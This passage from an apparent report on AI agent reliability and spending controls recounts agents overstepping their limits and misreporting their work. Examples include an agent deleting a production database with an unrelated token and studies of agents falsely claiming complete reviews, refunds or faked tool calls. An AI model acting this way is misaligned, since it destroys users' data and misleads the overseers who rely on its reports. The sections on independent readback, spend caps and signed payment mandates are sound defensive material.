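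The agent had been doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing. According to Bubbles, the agent found that two credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume (a virtual disk). It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created that token to add and remove domain names, but it also allowed its holder to delete live volumes, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

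The agent seems to have made at least three assumptions: that deleting the volume would fix the mismatch, that the volume mattered only to staging, and that it could use any token it found. The second was the most damaging and probably the easiest to check. Requesting the volume's details or looking at its contents should have revealed live customer data. According to Particle's *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent wrote in its explanation that it had guessed instead of verifying.

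PocketOS had also wrongly assumed that a token for domain names could not delete a database. Limiting what the token could do would have stopped the agent from deleting the database, even if all the agent's guesses had been wrong.

Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both. If someone had only damaged a table, PocketOS could have restored it from the previous day's copy. Grigorev was similarly surprised when AWS deleted his automated backups along with his database. An operator can check for this risk in advance by asking which single command would delete both the data and the backup.

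Accounts of the recovery differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". But The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* says the data was eventually recovered, and Particle says Railway reported this too. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion, but that a full reconstruction would take weeks. The early reports of permanent loss were therefore probably wrong about most of the data, though it is less clear whether every record was recovered.

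Crane blamed both the agent and Railway, and accused the industry of marketing AI safety faster than it delivers it. Railway responded by delaying deletions so that customers have time to cancel them. Crane says Cursor's agent broke explicit rules against destructive actions, and he published the agent's "written confession" as evidence. The Verge advises caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot. The evidence that the deletion happened does not depend on the confession. For the claim about broken rules, Cursor's logs would be better evidence, since they could show which rules the agent had received and which commands it ran.

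### A disputed interruption at AWS

In another case, Amazon denies that AI was to blame. The Decoder relays a Financial Times report that Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, deleted and recreated a customer-facing system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed "user error", namely misconfigured access controls, and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*, Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption and called the newspaper's claim of a second incident affecting AWS "entirely false". Both sides could be right about the main incident, because misconfigured permissions can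 allow an agent to carry out a bad choice. Amazon described the involvement of AI tools as "a coincidence", which is hard to assess without knowing what Kiro was trying to do.

### How often agents claim work they have not done

These incidents became news because they were unusual or embarrassing, so they can't show how common false reports are. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured false reports directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five tasks that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a Terraform configuration or a payments service awaiting release. Each model tried each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of them. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

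The researchers then compared the agent's report with the record of its tool calls. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete reviews, the agent said it had reviewed everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 misled the user least often, in 59 per cent of its incomplete reviews, and GPT-5.6 Luna most often, in 96.2 per cent.

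The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 76.8 per cent, but their users knew that the files still needed checking.

Requiring the agent to divide the work among helpers led to more complete reviews, but 83 to 100 per cent of the remaining incomplete ones, depending on the model, still did not disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues note that, in its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges a related fault, in which the model passes on its helpers' claims without checking them.

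These rates are probably higher than an operator would see in everyday work. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs of the simulated customer-service tasks in τ²-Bench, by models from eight families. For the 1,730 runs that failed the test's automatic scoring, Advani labelled the agents' closing messages by their wording. In 616 of these runs, the agent said it had done something it had not, such as issuing a refund. A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5 per cent.

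The next table puts the two studies side by side. The percentages of all runs for customer service are calculated from Advani's figures.

| Test | Runs | Failed or incomplete | False claims among those | False claims among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reviews | 1,140 | 774 | 53% | 36% |
| Airline customer service | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail customer service | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
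| Telecom customer service | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | under 0.5% |

The last column is more useful than the one before it to an operator who receives a report of success. A model that rarely fails will rarely report a false success, even if it misreports half of its failures.

The telecom figure is very low. The simulated customer can see whether the phone works and is likely to object immediately to a false claim of success. In the airline and retail tests, only the agent can check the records. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the telecom tasks differ in other ways and produced only 15 false successes.

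*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) also reports a low rate, with false claims of completion ending 1.6 per cent of runs in one of its tests. However, the same test stopped 22.7 per cent of runs because the agent left out a required progress marker, so some agents never got far enough to make a false final claim.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks that the company chose because they tend to produce dishonest reports. On these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as the newer Astra, but an operator can't work out from that ratio how many of Astra's reports are false. OpenAI also took 54,218 past programming tasks from its own staff and had both models continue them with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62 per cent of Astra's tasks and 19.46 per cent of Sol's. Minor misbehaviour includes overclaiming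 success and other faults, so the rate of false reports alone is probably lower.

It is less certain why agents do this. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards convincing reports because the work behind them is harder to check. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its older model o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came after that change but still misled the user in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues did not test Astra.

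Asking a second model to review the agent's account barely worked in Advani's tests. He gave five models the records of successful runs and false successes and measured how well they could tell them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.64. The models tended to believe confident wording. A much simpler program that counted words and phrases scored about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, compared with 13 per cent for the best model, although half of its flags were false alarms. Newer models may be better judges, but they would still have only a description of the work to judge.

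### Independent readback

A more reliable method is independent readback, in which the operator checks the live system for the claimed result through a channel the agent did not write. If the agent reports that a page is online, the operator opens the page. If it reports a refund, the operator looks at the payment provider's records.

The channel a report comes through matters because an agent's mistake can also affect its own checks. The climbing gym's agent kept testing its program on the one phone that was bound to work. A status page built by the agent may display "all systems running" whatever happens. Replit's agent reportedly invented test results. Even the record of an agent's tool calls can be wrong. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. At least 96 of about 1,300 records in that investigation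 showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Suppose a small ferry company asks an agent to launch a new booking site, move 8,412 bookings to a new database and shut down the old server. Before the agent starts, the manager exports the bookings to a file the agent can't reach. She also creates a read-only key to the hosting account and doesn't share it. The agent later reports that all three tasks are finished, and she checks each claim.

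| Agent's claim | Manager's check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The new site is live | She opens the public address on her phone and looks for a Sunday sailing that appears only in the new timetable | The sailing is there |
| The site uses the new database | She books a seat under an unusual name, then searches the new database for it with her own key | The booking is there |
| All 8,412 bookings have moved | She compares the new database with her export | All 8,412 are there, but 311 have lost their phone numbers |
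| The old server is off | She lists the running servers in every region with her own key | The old server and a forgotten test server are still running |

The first two claims are true, the third is only partly true, and the fourth is false. If each server costs 25 cents an hour, the last check saves $360 over the next thirty days. The agent may have sent a valid request to shut down the old server and never checked whether it worked, so the result doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive her. She gives the agent the list of faults and repeats the checks after it reports fixing them.

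The third check would not have found the missing phone numbers if she had only counted the bookings. A count can't detect damaged or invented records if the total matches what she expected. A program can easily compare every booking, but if she had to do it by hand, she could check a random sample. With 311 faulty bookings out of 8,412, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 53 per cent of the time, and a sample of 100 about 98 per cent.

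She also needs a check before the agent does anything irreversible. Before it shuts down the old server, she can look for bookings that arrived there in the past hour, which would show that customers are still using it. Readback after the deletion could only have confirmed that PocketOS's database was gone, but a similar check on the Railway volume beforehand could have saved it.

Readback finds only the faults someone thinks to look for. The ferry manager's four checks would not reveal that the agent had made the customer database public, or that the new site will fail overnight when a temporary password expires. She can repeat the checks the next morning and add new ones when something goes wrong. She could also have a program run them after every change, but should keep it where the agent can't edit it.

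## Why cloud budgets did not stop the charges

The ferry manager found the forgotten test server by listing the running servers. A cloud budget would have led her to it more slowly, because a budget counts a server only after its cost appears in the account's billing data. InfoQ notes that in the DN42 case and the $14,000 AWS key theft, the operators learned of the spending from their credit cards.

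### From a server to an email

AWS records a server's usage, calculates the charge and adds it to the spending data in Cost Explorer. According to AWS, that data can be up to 24 hours old. AWS Budgets compares the data with the amount the customer has chosen and sends an alert if the spending is higher.

Suppose a museum gives an agent an AWS account with a monthly budget of $100. At 6 pm on Monday, the agent launches servers that together cost $50 an hour. The table shows what happens if the cost data is 24 hours old and AWS sends the alert as soon as the recorded cost reaches $100.

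| Time | Event | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 6:05 pm | The launch appears in AWS's log of actions | $4 |
| Monday, 8 pm | The real spending reaches the budget | $100 |
| Tuesday, 8 pm | The cost data reaches $100 and AWS sends an email | $1,300 |
| Wednesday, 9 am | Someone reads the email and stops the servers | $1,950 |

A smaller budget would hardly help. If the museum had chosen $50, the email would have arrived an hour earlier and saved $50.

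AWS may also not send the email when it is needed. It sends an alert on actual spending only once per budget period, when spending first reaches the chosen amount. If an ordinary expense sets off the alert on the 3rd of the month, it won't warn the museum about the agent's servers on the 20th. Customers can ask for alerts on forecast spending, but AWS needs about five weeks of usage data to make a forecast, so a new account can't get these alerts yet.

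Besides sending emails, AWS Budgets lets a customer set up a budget action, which stops servers or removes the permission to create new ones when spending reaches a set amount. However, budget actions depend on the same late data, and they may not stop the spending once they run. Many live systems use Auto Scaling, and if a budget action stops one of their servers, Auto Scaling restarts it or launches another unless a second action removes its permission to do so.

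### The $30,000 that anomaly detection missed

AWS also has Cost Anomaly Detection, which looks for spending that is unusual for the account, regardless of the budget. It runs about three times a day on the same Cost Explorer data, so it can take up to 24 hours to detect a problem. It also needs ten days of history for each service, so when an agent starts using an expensive service for the first time, the tool has nothing to compare the cost with.

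By default, AWS emails a daily summary of anomalies in which spending is both more than $100 and more than 40 per cent above the expected amount. An account that normally spends $1,000 could therefore spend an extra $390 without triggering an email. These thresholds prevent many trivial alerts, and customers can change them.

In May 2026, the newsletter Last Week in AWS discussed a $30,000 bill that AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection had missed. The charges were for Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. AWS billed them through its Marketplace, where other companies sell their products, and the tool did not monitor Marketplace charges. AWS had documented this exclusion and advised customers to set an ordinary budget for such charges, but a customer could easily assume that a tool for detecting unusual AWS spending covered a model running on AWS.

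Credits from AWS's programme for startups then hid the cost for weeks, until an invoice arrived. An AWS budget can either subtract credits from spending or ignore them. If it subtracts them, spending looks close to zero until the credits run out. A budget that ignored credits would have shown the problem about a day late, which would have been soon enough because the charges continued for weeks.

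The newsletter does not identify what made the calls, so an agent may not have been involved, but the case is still evidence of a gap in AWS's monitoring. On 19 August, AWS (2026) announced that Cost Anomaly Detection now covers other companies' models on Bedrock with no setup required, though the tool still cannot detect unusual spending until the cost data arrives.

### Watching actions instead of costs

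CloudTrail, AWS's log of actions, records requests such as launching a server or calling a model. AWS says CloudTrail delivers a record to storage in about five minutes on average. Another service, EventBridge, can pass the record on in close to real time. An operator can set an alert for a particular action, such as launching a very large server. In the museum's case, such an alert would have gone out when the servers had cost about $4.

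Action alerts require more thought than a budget because the log records actions but not their prices, so the operator has to decide in advance which actions are suspicious. A server with 48 processors is clearly unusual for a museum. But if the museum's agent calls a model hundreds of times a day, a single call is normal, and a useful alert would have to count the calls and go off when there are far too many in, say, ten minutes.

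Alerts based on individual calls are worse than cost alerts at finding slow losses. A forgotten server produces one launch record but adds charges to the account for months. Amazon's failed $1.8 million project went over budget for five months, and its calls to the model might have looked normal throughout. A day-old cost report would have been more useful than any record of individual calls. Operators therefore need alerts on both costs and individual calls.

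Neither kind stops charges when nobody is awake to respond. AWS customers can use a service control policy, a rule that blocks chosen actions in an account even if the agent's key allows them. If the rule forbids large servers, AWS refuses a request for one and there is no charge. InfoQ argues that existing controls of this kind would have blocked the requests behind both the DN42 incident and the $14,000 theft. This is mostly right, but an agent that can't launch large servers may still be able to run up charges by launching many small ones.

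### Two stolen keys and an open web address

The damage in the $14,000 theft was worse because the stolen keys gave full access to Bedrock and every model was available by default. In 2025, AWS had removed the switch that customers used to turn on individual models. The agency had built a chatbot that was supposed to use Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and expected a bill of less than $100.

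Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a larger theft, at a Mexican software company with three developers. The company normally spent $180 a month on Gemini, Google's AI models. A thief used its key to generate text and images costing $82,314.44 in 48 hours, nearly 7,000 times the company's normal spending of about $12 over two days. The account comes from a Reddit post by one of the developers, who asked why Google had no basic protection against such a jump.

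The thief may have got the key without breaking in. Google's API keys used to mainly identify a project, but once someone turns on Gemini in that project, the same keys can also be used to run up AI charges. The security company Truffle Security has warned that anyone who can copy an old key may now be able to spend money with it.

The third bill did not require a stolen key. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes how Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, ran up about $18,400 in charges overnight. Months earlier, he had published an application at a public web address, which he had not shared. An attacker found the address and sent more than 60,000 requests, and Google's own software attached Davies's key to each one.

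Davies had set a budget of about $7, but it only sent alerts. His account also had a real limit of $2,000. When the charges passed $1,000, Google automatically moved him to a higher tier with a limit of at least $20,000. The original limit would have prevented roughly nine-tenths of the bill if it had held. Automatic increases make sense for a business that is gaining customers, but a thief or a runaway loop also causes a sudden rise in spending.

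By the time Davies received the alert the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to his card. Google charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to its support staff. A different customer reported that their bill rose from $44,000 to $128,000 after they had paused the service. Some of these later charges may have been for earlier use that was billed late. A rising bill therefore doesn't reliably show that spending is continuing, so an operator has to check whether the service is still accepting requests.

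Thieves with stolen keys ran up the first two of these bills, and an outsider using an exposed application ran up the third. Only the DN42 bill came from an agent. All four bills were possible because the provider carried out requests that appeared to come from the customer and added up the cost later. The thefts therefore give a fair idea of how much an agent with the same access could spend before a budget alert arrived. They probably overstate what a typical faulty agent would spend, since a thief is trying to use as much as possible. The DN42 agent's bill averaged $272 an hour, compared with about $1,715 for the Gemini thief.

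### What a faster cut-off would have saved

Neither theft seems to have involved committed charges, so the earlier loss formula reduces to the spending rate multiplied by the time until the spending stops. The next table assumes the thieves spent at a steady rate.

| | AWS keys | Gemini key |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | $14,000 in 24 hours | $82,314 in 48 hours |
| Average rate | $583 an hour | $1,715 an hour |
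| Loss if spending stopped after one hour | $583 | $1,715 |
| Loss if spending stopped after five minutes | $49 | $143 |

A one-hour cut-off would have saved $13,417 in the first case and $80,599 in the second, or 96 and 98 per cent of the bills. A five-minute cut-off would have saved only $534 and $1,572 more. On these figures, a provider could prevent most of the damage without calculating every charge instantly.

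The rates were probably not steady, though. If the thieves spent the whole $14,000 in four hours, the rate was $3,500 an hour, and a one-hour cut-off would have saved 75 per cent of the bill and a five-minute cut-off 98 per cent. A one-hour cut-off would have saved nothing in the case of the accounting agent that reportedly spent $50,000 in less than an hour.

### Google's spend caps

On 28 July 2026, Google released spend caps as a public preview. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes of spending reaching the limit. To do this, Google uses quick estimates instead of waiting for the final costs.

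Google Cloud lists four services eligible for monthly caps: the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. The last two run customers' programs on demand. Each cap covers only one service in one project, so an operator who wants to cap all four in ten projects has to create 40 caps.

When estimated spending passes the cap, Google starts refusing new requests but still finishes those already under way. It charges for them and for anything else the customer spent before the block took effect, so it advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they are willing to pay. Customers also keep paying for fixed commitments, such as model capacity reserved in advance. Google does not delete any data or resources.

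The Mexican company could have capped its Gemini API spending at $360, twice its usual monthly bill. At the thief's average rate, spending would have reached the cap in about 13 minutes. If Google had then taken ten minutes to block further requests, the thief would have spent another $286, and the company would have lost about $650 instead of $82,314.

The estimates use list prices and ignore discounts and credits. A company with a 30 per cent discount and a $1,000 cap would lose the service when it had spent about $700. But credits can't hide the spending as they did in the $30,000 Bedrock case.

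After a spend cap takes effect, someone with the right permission can lift it with a click, though service may take up to an hour to return to normal. The cap won't take effect again that month unless they also raise the amount, which a manager trying to get a website working might forget to do. An agent whose credential includes permission to manage spend caps might also lift the cap itself. Even if nobody lifts the cap, it resets at the start of the next month, and an agent still stuck in a loop can begin spending again.

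Google Cloud's caps would not have stopped servers like those the DN42 agent rented on AWS, because the four eligible services do not include Compute Engine, which rents out servers. If an agent rented five large servers on Compute Engine and then reached its cap on Gemini calls, the servers would keep adding charges.

Google had introduced spending caps a few months earlier, but only for the Gemini API. PPC Land (2026) reports that the caps became available on 16 March in AI Studio, Google's website for building with Gemini, and that competitors such as OpenAI had offered hard limits long before. Google also now requires customers to pay in advance when they first move to a paid Gemini account. But neither protection helps a customer who sets no limit and lets the balance refill automatically, as Albergotti's top-ups at OpenAI showed.

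### AWS's spend limit

AWS followed in September 2026 with a monthly spend limit for each project, as Help Net Security's *AWS’s new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) describes. The limit is part of a new sign-up process that AWS is gradually releasing to new customers only. The minimum limit is $20 a month.

This limit is much broader than Google's. When a project reaches it, AWS stops all the project's resources, including rented servers, but keeps the data. The owner has to raise the limit to start the project again, and may have to restart some resources by hand. If the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the data.

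AWS also offers three optional controls that act before a project reaches its limit:

| Expected time to the limit | What AWS does | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 days | Blocks the launch of new resources | A busy website can't add servers |
| About 5 days | Pauses resources that have been idle for 14 days | A rarely used system may be unavailable when someone needs it |
| About 4 days | Pauses the resources that cost the most | A live application may stop working |

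In the last case, "pauses" can mean that AWS terminates or deletes what the customer was using. For a rented server, AWS copies its disks and then terminates it. For a customized AI model running on reserved capacity, AWS deletes both the capacity and the model, and the customer has to train the model again.

These early controls suit spending that rises over days. The DN42 agent, at its average rate, would reach a $50 limit in 11 minutes, so the limit itself would have to stop the servers. AWS does not say how quickly the limit would stop them. It describes the limit as a type of AWS budget, which suggests the limit may rely on the same delayed data.

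However, AWS appears to absorb the cost of its own delay, while Google bills the customer for any overrun. AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay for the project each month before tax, and its instructions for restarting a project mention "usage that was not charged". Absorbing that cost would give AWS a good reason to make its cut-off fast.

Customers with older accounts can't use the limit yet. People who only want to learn or experiment can instead choose AWS's free account plan, which cannot produce a bill, according to Vogel's *You Deleted Everything and AWS Is Still Charging You*. AWS closes the account when its credits run out or after six months, whichever comes first.

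### The case against hard caps

The main argument against hard caps is that they can take down a working service. *The Sky's the Limit* (2023), written before AWS offered a general spending limit, lists this problem and says businesses find it hard to choose the right cap. Help Net Security points out that the traffic that makes an application worth keeping online also uses up its budget. If the theatre owner from the first example based a cap on quiet months, the ticket page might go down on the morning a popular show went on sale. An attacker could also take the page down by sending enough requests to reach the cap.

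Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, expects that most businesses and individuals would rather see errors than a surprise bill of more than $10,000. He wants providers to turn on hard caps by default and let customers remove them by ticking a clearly worded box. This default seems right for new accounts and personal projects, where a few hours offline usually does little harm. It is less clearly right for a large shop, which could lose more than $10,000 in sales during a one-hour outage. But such a shop probably has staff who can decide whether to remove the cap, while a student with a first AWS account may not know the risk exists.

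Another reply is that a cap can block new use without deleting anything, as several services already do. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes a limit that rejects a quantum computing task before creating it if the task would exceed the remaining budget. On Amazon Quick, an AI service for businesses, administrators can limit each user's consumption, and AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports per-user resource limits* (2026) says that existing content remains when a user reaches the limit. Google's caps also do not delete data.

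This is a good answer to the fear of losing data, but it doesn't prevent an outage. If the theatre's page uses a capped service to process each order, customers can't buy tickets once the cap is reached, even though past orders are safe. This approach also works badly for servers and storage, which cost money as long as they exist. If a cap only blocks new servers, the old ones keep running up charges until the provider shuts them down. The provider may also have to delete stored data to stop the storage charges. It is much easier to make a cap on model calls both effective and harmless.

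Caps also depend on the provider's cost data being correct. On 17 July 2026, a faulty configuration change at AWS inflated customers' estimated charges, in some cases to quadrillions of dollars. The error also set off budget and anomaly alerts, according to an Amazon explanation quoted in The Stack. Nobody owed these amounts, but Engadget's *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* quotes one user who "panicked and destroyed everything on this account". Automatic cut-offs based on the same estimates could have shut down many working services at once. AWS says it has since changed its alarms to stop the billing calculation immediately if a similar error occurs. A provider could also refuse to act on an obviously impossible figure, such as a trillion-dollar bill for a small website.

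Operators can avoid much of this conflict by keeping experiments and live services in separate projects. AWS says its limits are meant mainly for experiments and learning, and for live systems only where a brief pause is acceptable. The theatre owner could give the agent a test project with a $20 limit and keep the ticket page in another project with a much higher limit and alerts for unusual actions. If the agent's credential worked only in the test project, its mistakes would cost little and would not close the ticket page.

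## Payment systems built for agents

A test project with a $20 limit protects the theatre owner only after someone has opened the account and given the provider a card. Several companies have built systems that let an agent do both, or pay for services without an account. The systems differ mainly in how much they limit the agent and what proof they give a seller that the user agreed to the purchase.

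### Accounts and payments through Stripe Projects

Stripe Projects, which Cloudflare and Stripe announced in April 2026, lets an agent pick services from a catalogue, open accounts and buy domains. The user doesn't have to read the full catalogue, which Cloudflare describes as "arguably overwhelming to humans", so the agent can sign them up with a company they have never heard of.

Because Stripe vouches for the user, Cloudflare can open a new account without showing the user a sign-up page. If the user's email address already has an account, Cloudflare asks the user to grant access to that account.

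Stripe's payment token (unrelated to the text tokens that AI companies charge for) stands in for the card. The provider can use the token to charge for single purchases, subscriptions and metered use.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four steps that still need a human: logging in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing, and deciding whether to merge the agent's code into the project. The article quotes a walkthrough that praises these "human gates" for being placed where there are legal and financial consequences. However, the first three steps mostly happen during setup and the fourth is about code, so a user who sets up billing in April may have no part in what the agent buys in June.

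### What the $100 limit covers

Stripe's default limit of $100 a month applies to each provider separately, so an agent using ten providers can spend $1,000 a month. InfoQ reports that Stripe Projects works with several dozen providers, and an agent using 36 of them could spend $3,600 a month. The agent chooses the providers, so it can raise its total limit by adding more.

Stripe sets the limit, and other companies may not have one. Cloudflare invites any company with logged-in users to play the same role as Stripe, and it mentions no default limit for those companies. Someone who used two such companies could be charged through both.

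For a single service, $100 is still a useful limit. InfoQ quotes an example from the developer Patrick Hughes in which an agent retries a metered call overnight and turns a $5 task into a $400 bill. With one provider and the default limit, the loss should stop at around $100. Cloudflare does not explain how quickly the limit takes effect, or what happens to a live website when its provider can no longer charge. It suggests that users who raise the limit set budget alerts, but alerts don't stop spending.

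The limit also doesn't prevent useless purchases that stay below it. An agent could buy eight unwanted domains a month at $12 each without reaching $100. An unused $15 monthly subscription would stay well under the limit but cost $180 a year. The limit doesn't apply to harmful actions that cost nothing, such as deleting a database.

Cloudflare's demonstration video appears to show an unwanted purchase. According to a commenter quoted by InfoQ, the user asked for a "superseal" domain ending in .club, and the agent bought one ending in .cc. InfoQ does not say whether the .club name was available. If it wasn't, the agent should have asked before buying a different one.

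Hughes points out that purchases like this "do not unwind", because the registrar keeps the money. He recommends a spending cap for each run and an identifier for each purchase, so that a retry doesn't buy the same thing twice. Both would reduce losses from a loop, but neither would have caught the wrong domain ending.

Other critics worried about who controls the new accounts. One recalled that the hosting company Fly.io used to open accounts for its customers with Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and customers could reach those accounts only through Fly.io. Stripe says users of Stripe Projects own their accounts, pay providers directly at standard rates, and can audit the changes. This should make it easier to leave. But a user could still end up with ten accounts they have never looked at, any of which might contain a forgotten server.

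### Signed mandates in AP2

Stripe's limit controls how much an agent spends. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is also meant to prove what the user agreed to. It uses payment mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and within what limits. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check which key made the signature and whether the text has changed since.

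AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate, which covers the payment. If the user is present, they see the final order and approve it. If they are away, they approve limits in advance. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out how a purchase works in the user's absence:

1. The agent drafts the limits and sends them to an approval screen, which must run on ordinary software with no language model involved.
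2. The user reads the limits and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The screen signs the two mandates and adds the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. The agent puts together an order, and the seller signs it.
4. The agent signs a second pair of mandates for that exact order.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the payment with the user's limits. If it passes, the wallet issues a payment token for the order.
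6. The seller compares the order with the user's limits on what the agent may buy, then starts the payment. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The seller and the processor return signed receipts.

A hash, a short code calculated from the order, links the payment to that order. If anyone changes the order, the hash no longer matches and the checks fail.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to make these checks. This is its main strength, because a program that compares two prices doesn't rely on the judgment of an agent that may have misunderstood the request or been misled by a hostile web page.

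AP2's protection is weaker in other places. It allows the agent's provider to sign for the user, and the evidence of consent then depends on that company's honesty and security. Under another AP2 rule, the agent is not supposed to reuse the same limits for a new order unless it has received a receipt showing that the last one failed. Because this rule depends on the agent's compliance, the wallet should also keep its own record of what it has approved. Otherwise, several orders placed at once could exceed the limit, as Khan's sub-agents did with their shared budget. The current version of AP2 does not cover passing mandates from one agent to another.

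### One domain, at most $20, today

Suppose the secretary of the Larkfield Choir asks an agent to buy a domain while she is at work. She allows it to buy one domain, today only, for at most $20, from a registrar she trusts. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has fields for the amount, the payee and the date. The amount is in cents, so the agent has to enter $20 as 2000. One of AP2's examples uses a decimal point instead, and a developer who copied it could set a limit of 20 cents, which would block purchases rather than allow expensive ones.

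AP2's *Checkout Mandate* can limit the purchase to certain merchants and to items with certain product numbers. Suppose the registrar uses one product number for every one-year registration, whatever the domain name. The table shows three orders the agent might place.

| Check | "Larkfield" for $12 | "Larkfield" with a premium ending for $35 | "Larkfeild" for $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registrar is on the list | Pass | Pass | Pass |
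| The order is for one domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The price is at most $20 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The payment is today | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Result | The choir gets its domain | The wallet refuses and nobody pays | The choir gets a misspelled domain |

If the agent tries to buy the $35 domain, the wallet returns an error, and the agent can look for a cheaper one or ask the secretary. If the agent misspells the choir's name, the purchase passes every check, because the secretary limited the price, date, seller and quantity but not the spelling.

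She could have prevented this by approving one exact name, provided the registrar gave each name its own product number. Such a limit would also have blocked the .cc domain in Cloudflare's video. A mandate can prevent more mistakes when the user leaves fewer choices to the agent. But she would have had to choose the name and check that it was available, which is most of the work she wanted the agent to do.

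Even so, the choir can lose at most $20 in payments under this mandate. A standing mandate can be much riskier because AP2 allows repeated payments. One of its examples permits one payment a month for a year, and another sets a total budget of $1,000.

A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can also require them to confirm the purchase, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. Under AP2's first version, merchants were expected to weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. A registrar has little reason to ask for confirmation, since the secretary might be busy and the sale might fall through. If customers can't return domains, the registrar also has less reason to worry about selling the wrong one.

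### What happens if the choir complains

AP2's mandates and receipts can show what the secretary approved, what the registrar offered and what the wallet allowed. The current version does not specify how to use this evidence to settle a dispute.

The first version of AP2 gave guidance on two kinds of wrong purchase. It described the guidance as non-binding because each payment network sets its own liability rules. If the user approved the final order, the signed order shows that they accepted the wrong item. If the agent bought something outside the user's limits, the mandate shows the mismatch.

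The misspelled domain fits neither description, because the secretary never saw the order and the agent stayed within her limits. Under the first version, she would also have signed the agent's plain-language summary of her request. A summary that said "a domain for the Larkfield Choir" would have been useful evidence that she had not wanted "Larkfeild". The current mandates have no standard field for such a summary, though developers can add their own kinds of limit.

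### Payment over HTTP

A mandate is cumbersome for a purchase that costs a cent. The x402 protocol, started by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is designed for small payments between programs. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, describes how x402 uses the web's "payment required" code, 402.

Suppose an agent asks a weather service for a forecast. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The agent signs a payment, typically in a stablecoin. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value, such as one dollar. The agent repeats the request with the payment attached, and the server checks the payment and sends the forecast.

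The agent needs no account with the weather service, and no bill arrives later. The reply also indicates that payment is required, so the agent is less likely to mistake the refusal for a bug. But the agent signs only a payment, so any limit on what it may buy has to come from its wallet.

If the forecast is for the wrong city, the buyer has little protection. The blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, shows that the agent paid but not what the server sent back. Blockchain payments generally can't be reversed, so the buyer would have to persuade the seller to give a refund.

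Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo developed a similar system, the Machine Payments Protocol. An agent can pay for each request separately, or set money aside at the start and sign small vouchers as it uses the service. The second method should suit an agent that makes thousands of calls, and the amount set aside can limit its spending.

### Card tokens for agents

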